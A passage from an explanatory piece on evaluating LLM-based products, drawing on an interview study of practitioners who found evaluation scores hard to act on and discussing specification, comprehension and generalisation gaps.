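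Drafting criteria before the prompt is clear may also help. Shankar and colleagues found that people change their criteria as they grade outputs, so a developer may learn what the instruction should say by trying to grade. Grading 20 outputs by hand would be enough, and without an automated evaluator the developer would have less to throw away when the criteria changed.

### Scores that lead to no changes

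A team that evaluates its product may still not know how to act on the results. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with 19 people who worked on LLM-based products. They included engineers, designers, data scientists and marketers, at employers ranging from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

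Sometimes the result was too vague. One team's chatbot struck a tester as patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. They accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation. In other cases the result was a precise number with too many possible causes. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was hard to improve without knowing what had caused it. Another said they had to build a separate set of tests to find out which combination of six components was responsible.

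The three gaps explain part of this. The team with the patronising chatbot had a comprehension gap, because they didn't know how some users would take its replies. They probably also had a specification gap, if the prompt didn't describe the tone they wanted. A score of 4.6 can combine failures from all three gaps, which need different repairs, so a team can't work out what to change from the score alone. They would have to sort the individual failures by gap.

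Some evaluations had a specification gap of their own. One company measured "groundedness", or whether answers were based on the retrieved documents, because its staff objected to that measure least. This agreement doesn't show that the measure captures what anyone values. Another participant described users who were delighted with a response that the technical staff considered a bug. An evaluator that followed the technical staff's view would have counted that response as a failure.

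But the gaps don't show which component is at fault. A team that knows it has a generalisation failure may still have to work out whether the retrieval system, the model or one of several settings caused it. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, which is also the most direct way to attribute a failure to a gap. One participant's team linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test at least showed which requirement the product hadn't met.

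The researchers also defend the informal "vibe checks" that 12 of the participants started with. They think the way LLMs behave makes these checks necessary, and that better metrics won't replace them. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners find them useful, but they can't show how many failures the checks catch, because the researchers relied on what people said about their work. The researchers also recruited partly through professional networks and conferences, so they may have missed teams that had given up on evaluation.

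Other obstacles had little to do with any of the gaps. At the company that measured groundedness, a participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and the best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant said that when problems were found late in development, colleagues launched anyway and promised to deal with them later. More accurate scores wouldn't have helped either team much. They needed to agree beforehand on how they would respond to a bad result, for example by removing the agent's access to the refund tool if more than 1% of its refunds exceed the limit.
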